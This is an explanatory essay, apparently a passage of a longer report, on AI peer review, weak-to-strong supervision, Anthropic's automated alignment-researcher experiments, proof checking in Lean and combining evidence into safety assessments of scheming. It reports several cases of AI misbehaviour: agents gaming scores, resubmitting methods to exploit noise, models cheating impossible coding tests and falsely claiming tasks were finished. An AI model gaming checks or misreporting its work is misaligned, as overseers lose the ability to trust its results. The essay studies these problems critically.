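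The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had told them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. Models can also apply reporting standards that didn't exist in 2008. Still, 96% is a very high score, and a reviewer that keeps looking after the first serious flaw is useful. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the test has little in common with reviewing a typical life sciences paper.

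The faults in clinical trials are also unusually well documented, since medical researchers have spent decades writing guidelines about them. *SciReview* tests models on errors that are harder to find from a checklist. Experts plant a few plausible conceptual mistakes in a research text, avoiding anything a reader could look up. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely found every mistake in a text. The low scores are partly a result of the test's design, because finding every mistake is a strict standard and the experts had selected mistakes that leading models missed. But a safety team may also need to find every mistake.

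AI can also help human reviewers without reviewing the paper itself. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on about 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system commented on the human reviewers' drafts. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. Experts who didn't know which reviews had received help found the revised ones clearer and more informative. Even Li, who wants expert reviews written without AI influence, suggests that journals consider this kind of feedback. But a clearer review isn't necessarily more accurate. James Zou, one of the researchers, thinks judgement calls still need humans, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026).

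### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

In all these comparisons, people wrote most or all of the papers. In a laboratory with automated research, the author may be an AI too, perhaps the same model as the reviewer. A flaw gets through only if both of them miss it:

P(flaw gets through) = P(author misses it) × P(reviewer misses it | author missed it)

Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 10% of possible flaws. If their errors are independent, 1% of flaws get through. If the reviewer always misses what the author missed, 10% get through, the same as with no review. If the reviewer misses 60% of what the author missed, 6% get through.

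Tests with planted errors don't measure this second probability, because the experimenters didn't choose the errors based on what a particular AI author would overlook. A reviewer that finds 96% of planted errors could find far fewer of the errors that a copy of itself left in a paper. A copy can still help, because a model, like a person, can notice errors when reading that it overlooked when writing. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewing subagents raised many of the objections that the human graders later made.

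Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. It is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, based on the probability each model assigns to each option. The expected agreement is how often two equally accurate models would choose the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is about 65.3%, because they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time. If their observed agreement is 74%, κ is 0.25. A κ of 0 means that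 two models agree only as often as expected, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written exam answers without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

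A laboratory could use an AI reviewer from another developer, but this may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models are now old and the questions were multiple choice, so the study didn't measure how often two current systems would miss the same flaw in a paper.

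Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured how similar AI and human reviews were. They converted each review into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and wording, then compared the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, the average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviewers and 0.81 for humans. Reviews of different papers were also more alike when AI wrote them, at 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for humans. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

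Comparing wording exaggerates how much AI reviewers repeat each other, since two reviewers can use the same stock phrases to make different points. Kim and colleagues therefore counted two criticisms as overlapping only if they made the same point about the same part of a paper. By that count, 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 3% of pairs from different humans. An AI reviewer overlapped with a human hardly more than two humans did, so replacing one human on a three-person panel with an AI loses little variety. Replacing all three would lose a lot, because three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they commented on most of the same parts of the papers.

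Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and they can all be wrong for the same superficial reason. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Other researchers have also swayed AI reviewers with features unrelated to a paper's quality. An agent trained on AI reviewers' scores would learn whatever style raises those scores, just as models trained on human ratings learn the style raters like.

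### Which parts of a review an AI can do

The evidence that AI reviewers can replace experts is strongest for the more mechanical layers of judgement. An AI reviewer would probably notice that the invented paper on the lie-detecting probe omits how many probes the agent fitted. If it had the code, it would have a good chance of finding the near-copies in the test data. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) proposes limiting models to this sort of checking instead of using them as full reviewers. The main worry is that the AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers would be likely to lose track of a long record, such as an agent's logs.

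AI reviewers also seem strong at judging an experiment's design when its faults are ones the field has already documented. Now that the test that puts true and false answers after the same prompt is published, a model could well check whether the probe passes it. There is much less reason to expect a model to invent such a test for a new kind of experiment. AI reviews at AAAI-26 drew the most complaints on novelty and importance. People often disagree about importance too. When two of Kim's scientists rated the significance of the same criticism, they agreed only 60% of the time.

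Judging whether a false answer given on instruction counts as a lie is even harder. An AI reviewer with a weak grasp of a subfield's conventions may not see that the question matters. If it resembles the model that designed the experiment, it may also share the assumption it should question. Alignment has few settled conventions to learn from. None of the studies described here tested whether AI reviewers judge AI safety papers correctly, or whether they can tell what a result implies for the release of a real system.

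*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that developers of AI review tools should explain how the tools' signals relate to scientific quality for a particular decision. A tool that helps authors improve a draft may not help a laboratory decide whether to rely on a probe. Researchers could check this by giving AI reviewers the test suggested earlier for non-experts. They would include flawed safety papers written by AI agents and count the flaws that copies of those agents missed but other reviewers caught.

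In the meantime, a laboratory can make more use of an AI reviewer's objections, which an engineer can check, than of its approval.

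## When can a score or a proof checker replace a judge?

Some research results, like an AI reviewer's objections, can be useful even if nobody trusts their source. When the aim is to raise a number, a program can compute the number, and when the aim is to prove a theorem, a program can check the proof. Such a program could evaluate thousands of results for little more than the cost of running it, which would close much of the volume gap. But somebody first has to choose the number or state the theorem.

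### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong supervision is an alignment problem that comes with a number. In experiments, a weak model stands in for people and a stronger one for superhuman AI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the experiment at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
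2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. This score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

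A student could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has already learned a lot from its training text and may only need the labels to show it which task to do. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model with a teacher about as able as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the teacher and a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. Encouraging the student to make confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. Students did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the skill that RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that RLHF would scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

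The comparison with human supervisors is imperfect. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so they may copy their supervisors more easily than these students did. The students had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing, which included examples of the human-level performance that the experiment tried to bring out. No such text exists for superhuman performance. The third step requires ground truth, so researchers can't calculate PGR for a task that nobody can mark.

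### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent, which they call an automated alignment researcher (AAR), proposed, ran and analysed alignment experiments by itself. The agents worked separately but shared findings and code. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions an agent submitted. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, with a small Qwen model as the teacher and a Qwen model about eight times larger as the student.

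In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but still reached almost three times the human score.

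The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test questions also guided their search. A method could therefore score 0.97 partly because it suited those particular questions. To test this, the researchers moved the two best methods to new subjects, allowing changes only to their settings. The top method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human result on code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

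The agents' work has not yet helped a production model. Anthropic's news page says the company tried the agents' "most effective method" on Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the technical post, it tried a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own first guess, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. The best version improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the strong model's first guesses were too weak on the production data, possibly because their way of asking for them was too simple. The trial suggests that a method can depend on the models and data used to develop it, but it provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

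Some of the agents' entries gamed the score by exploiting features of the data or the scoring system, and the researchers disqualified them. Nobody on the team had predicted these exploits. On the maths and coding tasks, some shortcuts worked on the harder test questions that were supposed to expose them. The team now recommends testing any method that an agent discovers on entirely new datasets.

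People could still follow what the agents had done. The team spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than it would have needed to devise them, which supports the view of Leike, a co-author of the study, that evaluation is easier than generation. But the team expects that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

Anthropic hopes that a supervision method that worked across many subjects could also train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. Scores would then indirectly help with research that can't be scored. But it would be hard to confirm that the method worked there, since nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

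### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to mitigate ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user. They chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned against automating research that people are bad at judging.

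For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, without any results. One monitor checked the code against the rules, which forbade using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. A second monitor rejected the method if the code did something the paper didn't describe. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model and added it to a leaderboard.

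The safety team wanted to know whether the inventor of the lie-detecting probe had tried three hundred versions and reported only the best. They could have found out from a record like this one, which includes every attempt. The agent also committed to a description before it saw the score.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

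The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing the behaviour on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually helped in tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system invents situations to provoke the misbehaviour and another grades the conversation. When the researchers gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't carry over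 to other tests, so choosing several measures well seems to have mattered a great deal.

These tests are stronger than the April study's, but they have the same weakness as AI review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the Petri conversations, and it may miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the training.

### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the team tested them on the same benchmarks. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

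On deception, the six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents closed 85%. This comparison overstates the agents' lead, because the agents searched for the best method while the human figure is an average of single attempts. Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Both shared a central idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

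The people also had only one attempt, whereas the agents could see a score, find out what had gone wrong and try again, which they did about 150 times. The researchers therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the measures, agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

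The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The team excluded 39 of the 1,601 attempts after a monitor caught them breaking the rules, and this kind of resubmission was the most common offence. Scoring the winner again on fresh questions removes most of the bias, which is why the hidden benchmark is better evidence than the leaderboard.

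Another experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the Petri score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that such a small dataset could replace Anthropic's usual alignment training.

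All these measures are proxies for how a model would behave in use. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

### Reading the score correctly

Even when a program does the scoring, someone has to understand what a passing score means. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude found fixes for all ten failures without degrading the models' capabilities, but the evidence in the full study supports only a weaker claim.

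The researchers tested each retrained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. Because the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, a method's score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for it to fail. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed the check.

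Any one of these drops could be due to chance. But if training had no real effect, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. A safety team that saw only ten passes would get the wrong impression, which somebody who knew a little statistics would avoid by looking at the ten scores together.

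### Choosing and checking the measure

The researchers also started thirty runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Human expertise mattered more before the search began, when the team decided what to measure.

For deception, the team had to recognise that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different failures. It tested only lying under pressure, including on the hidden benchmark. An engineer who didn't know the difference might have used instructed lies in one set of tests and lies under pressure in the other, then blamed the agents when their method worked on one set but not the other. The invented probe paper also lacked this distinction.

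The team also read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check whether the answer key was right and whether the model was misbehaving or had only misunderstood the question. This is sensible but will catch only fairly serious problems. If one label in twenty is wrong, a random sample of 25 will contain no wrong labels 28% of the time. Reading a larger sample also won't help if the reader can't recognise a wrong label.

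Audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that even experts miss many such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a researcher in the right field several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had also reviewed them, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

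SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, using hidden tests to decide whether its code passes. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned. Another problem described one bug, but its tests also required fixes for two others.

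A good model had struggled with the 138 problems, so flaws were probably more common among them than among the other 362. Even if those 362 had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Some models also passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the hidden tests required a detail from the software's release notes, and the model mentioned that detail in its reasoning. The answer, or something close to it, was apparently in its training data.

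OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

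A test that is too strict wastes effort by rejecting good work, but one that checks too little accepts bad work, which is more dangerous if a laboratory relies on the score for safety. Engineers chose insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the AI agents in OpenAI's review chose it in only 4.1%. Agents were very useful for finding suspicious tasks, as they were for FrontierMath, but they seem to have been worse than the engineers at noticing what a test left out.

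Errors in a benchmark matter most when scores are high. An answer key that is 5% wrong hardly affects the comparison between a model that scores 20% and one that scores 40%. But if a model scores 90%, the faulty answers could account for half of the questions it is marked wrong on. A laboratory is most likely to rely on a model when its safety scores are close to perfect, so that is when it most needs someone to have checked the key.

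These three benchmarks also had an advantage over most alignment tests. Experts can settle whether a program works or what number solves an equation once they look closely. But they may never agree on the right label for an answer that is misleading but literally true.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proofs avoid many of these problems. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the rules of logic. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

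A proof checker's guarantee holds no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. A valid proof found after 10,000 failed attempts is also as good as one found on the first try, whereas the best of 150 scores may be partly luck.

Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Claude's contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform Claude used. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take five months.

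A mathematician doesn't have to read the whole proof. They can read the statement, which takes a line or two, and confirm that the proof rests on accepted assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and never uses "sorry", the word that marks a step the author hasn't proved. Of the AI research described so far, this comes closest to an NP certificate, which is quick to check however hard it was to find.

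The guarantee still depends on the software working correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny "proof" of the same theorem that Lean accepted because of a bug. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in a preliminary release of the next version. The bug isn't evidence against Claude's proof, which anyone can recheck with corrected software. But an agent that learns from Lean's results could find a similar bug by chance and learn to exploit it, much as the agents in April learned to exploit their scoring system.

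Even perfect software can't tell whether the formal statement is the one that the author had in mind. Compare these two:

- No positive *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2.
- No positive *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for every *n* greater than 2.

The "any" version is Fermat's theorem. The "every" version is only the statement that no single trio of numbers works for all values of *n*, and a good student could prove it. In any such trio, *a* and *b* would both be smaller than *c*, so *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ would become tiny compared with *c*ⁿ as *n* grew. Lean would accept the student's proof without warning that it doesn't prove Fermat's theorem.

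New problems are riskier to formalize than Fermat's Last Theorem, whose meaning mathematicians have had centuries to agree on. In September, Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all written in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch says these 18 are fairly simple and have passed an initial review, but that its staff aren't Lean experts and errors may remain.

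### Hundreds of proofs at once

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Lean accepts any correct proof, whether of 2 + 2 = 4 or of Fermat's Last Theorem. As AI systems produce more mathematics, mathematicians may spend more time judging which theorems matter than checking proofs. By August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints included an acknowledgement of AI use, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

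In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems, written as ordinary mathematical arguments. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI was publishing formal proofs in Lean, which software can check, alongside its manuscripts. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI system generated the arguments, and that OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

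Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems but didn't say how many others it had tried and failed to solve. That omission makes it hard to judge how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports the company's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need nearly 14 years to check them all. When Lean has accepted a proof, the expert needs to read only the definitions and the statement.

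*FrontierMath Erdős*, an early outside assessment by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's release solved many of its 68 problems at once. Epoch had selected those problems for their interest before OpenAI released the proofs, so this is some evidence that the results matter. Mathematicians still have to judge which of the 722 manuscripts contain a new idea and which combine known ones, because no program can currently do that.

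### How much alignment research could take this form?

Programmers already use tools such as Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* points out. Experts have found the proofs slow and difficult to write, which has limited their use. Claude's Fermat proof suggests that proofs are quickly becoming faster and easier to write, so more of the software around AI systems could soon come with them.

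Some alignment research consists of theorems and could be formalized in Lean now. The guarantees for debate are an obvious candidate, since an attempt to prove the first, mistaken version of the prover-estimator theorem in Lean would have failed. But even a formal proof of the corrected theorem wouldn't show whether real judges answer small questions correctly, which has to be tested by experiment.

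Claims about trained models are much harder to formalise. A theorem can describe a network's weights and a precisely defined set of inputs, but proving that a model never deceives its users would require a mathematical definition of deception in terms of what the model and its users believe. Researchers don't yet agree on which examples count as deception, so they seem far from a formal definition that most of them would accept.

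The paper on the lie-detecting probe contains some questions that a program could help to settle and at least one that it couldn't.

| Question about the probe | What a program could do | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test data overlap with the training data? | Check a proof that the code keeps all versions of a question together | What counts as a version of the same question |
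| Is the probe accurate? | Rerun the code and compute the score | Whether the labels are right and accuracy is the right measure |
| Does it detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie? | Score it on true and false answers that follow the same prompt | Whether other clues could give the answer away |
| Will it catch lies that a future model chooses to tell? | Nothing, without examples of such lies | Whether evidence from today's models is good enough |

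Scores can cover more of this research than proofs can, but only for failures that people have already noticed and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has no score to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A benchmark of 200 questions, about the average size in their study, would have a 1 in 500 chance of showing it. If the model held a million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

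Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. The August agents could try so many ideas because training a model and scoring it each took about half an hour. If each trial took a week, even a good measure would give them little to learn from. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

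## Can many research results be combined into one judgement that a model is safe?

Before a laboratory decides to release a model, someone has to weigh everything known about it, not just one benchmark or paper, and estimate how likely it is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. They argue that it can be badly wrong even if every AI agent involved is trying to help, and even if every paper behind it is correct.

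An assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), a risk report, a collection of test results or one person's opinion. A laboratory could also make an assessment implicitly by surveying its research staff.

The danger Bowkis and colleagues want to assess is scheming, by which they mean that a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The assessment estimates

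P(the next model is not scheming | all the evidence)

The estimated probability that a model is safe should be calibrated, so that about 95% of models given a 95% chance of being safe are safe. The estimated risk must also be low before the laboratory can release the model.

### A chain of assessments

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, a laboratory starts with Agent 0, which isn't scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align a more capable successor, Agent 1, and gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. If the evidence is good enough, the laboratory releases Agent 1 and has it help produce evidence about Agent 2. The hope is that each step is small enough for one agent to do the research needed to align the next.

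Early in the chain, people choose what to measure and write the assessment, while agents run experiments. Later, agents also invent the measures and write the assessments, and people are more like a funding body reading reports from its grantees. If an agent invents a flawed measure, the flaw affects all later research that tries to improve scores on that measure.

Each assessment also has to cover the agent's future research. Before relying on Agent 1, the laboratory must estimate whether people will be able to judge Agent 1's work well enough to assess Agent 2. The overall risk of a mistake grows with the number of assessments. If each of ten assessments has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe agent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

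Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with honest mistakes that leave a laboratory confident in an unsafe model. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail, which are that an agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, thinks "innocent" mistakes may be the more serious problem. People can notice when an AI isn't trying, even on easy tasks, but an AI that tries hard and fails may produce work that looks good both to people and to itself.

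Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment it may come too late, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the harm a released model does. By contrast, researchers who fail to make a model more capable can always try again, as a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out.

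### Why the errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. The reason with the best evidence is that agents produce more work, so there are more errors in total and reviewers may have to hurry. Reviewers are already a bottleneck for code at Anthropic. A larger body of research is also harder to combine, because any two results may depend on the same thing, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten papers to 499,500 with 1,000.

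The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues also provides direct evidence that training on human approval makes errors harder to see, though the experiment didn't involve safety research.

Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. Models' exam answers overlap, and the nine weak-to-strong agents had similar ideas. Both findings suggest this, but neither measures how often a whole set of safety papers would be wrong for the same reason.

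The claim that agents make unfamiliar mistakes, which human reviewers won't think to look for, is more of a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise an author from subtle clues, so a model might realise from the style of an agent-written test that it is being tested. They also cite the developers' figures for two models, both since superseded. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29% of samples. But these figures only show that models misbehave on hard tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The specialists who graded the two shadow evaluations had little trouble finding the agents' faults.

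Their remaining reason is entirely a prediction. The solution to aligning a superhuman system might depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. Lean can check a proof too long for anyone to read, but no such program exists for an argument that a model is safe.

### Ten papers that agree

Suppose a laboratory has ten papers, each testing a model in a different way. Each paper has a 0.9 probability of reporting a good result if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't, so one good result triples the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, ten good results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

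Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personalities. For the lie-detecting probe, the assumption might be that the lies a model tells on instruction resemble those it chooses to tell. Say there is a 0.2 probability that the assumption is false, and that if it is, every paper has a 0.9 probability of reporting a good result whether or not the model is safe. Then

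P(ten good results | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(ten good results | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.070

The ratio is only about 5 to 1, so someone who started with even odds should still think there is a 1 in 6 chance that the model is unsafe.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help. Three papers already give odds of 4.4 to 1, and a thousand could not raise them above 5 to 1. Testing the assumption, or finding evidence that doesn't depend on it, would help much more.

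| What the ten good results depend on | Odds in favour of safety | Chance the model is unsafe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 59,000 to 1 | 1 in 59,000 |
| One assumption, 20% likely to be false | 5 to 1 | 1 in 6 |
| One assumption, 2% likely to be false | 50 to 1 | 1 in 51 |
| Two unrelated assumptions, each 20% likely to be false and shared by five papers | 24 to 1 | 1 in 25 |

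More careful papers wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose each paper correctly allows for the 20% chance that its assumption is false, and so reports that its result favours safety by 2.1 to 1. A reader who multiplied the ten ratios would still get odds of about 2,000 to 1.

Some dependencies are harder to see than a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose that either exactly one of three tests fails or all three do, and that the four possible outcomes are equally likely. Each test then fails half the time, and any two look independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as independent tests would.

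The links can also change suddenly. If a new AI model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of their paper compared this to the pricing of complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how closely borrowers' defaults were linked. Each model was reasonable for that period, but together they were disastrous when prices fell. The commenter doubted that a better way of combining the models would have helped, because nobody using them had a reason to question their shared assumption.

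### Why splitting the question isn't enough

Debate and amplification split a hard question into easier ones, which could help a judge check each of the ten papers. But Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and linked to one another. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every step is true. The judge could get every step right and still reach odds of 2,000 to 1.

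A challenger in a debate who noticed the shared assumption could point it out. The judge would then have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false, which may be the hardest question. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate allows for errors that occur together, but it can't rule out an error caused by the shared assumption. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and the answers are all wrong together, the conclusion can also be wrong 20% of the time.

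Experiments with today's models may reveal little about how well debate would work with much stronger ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

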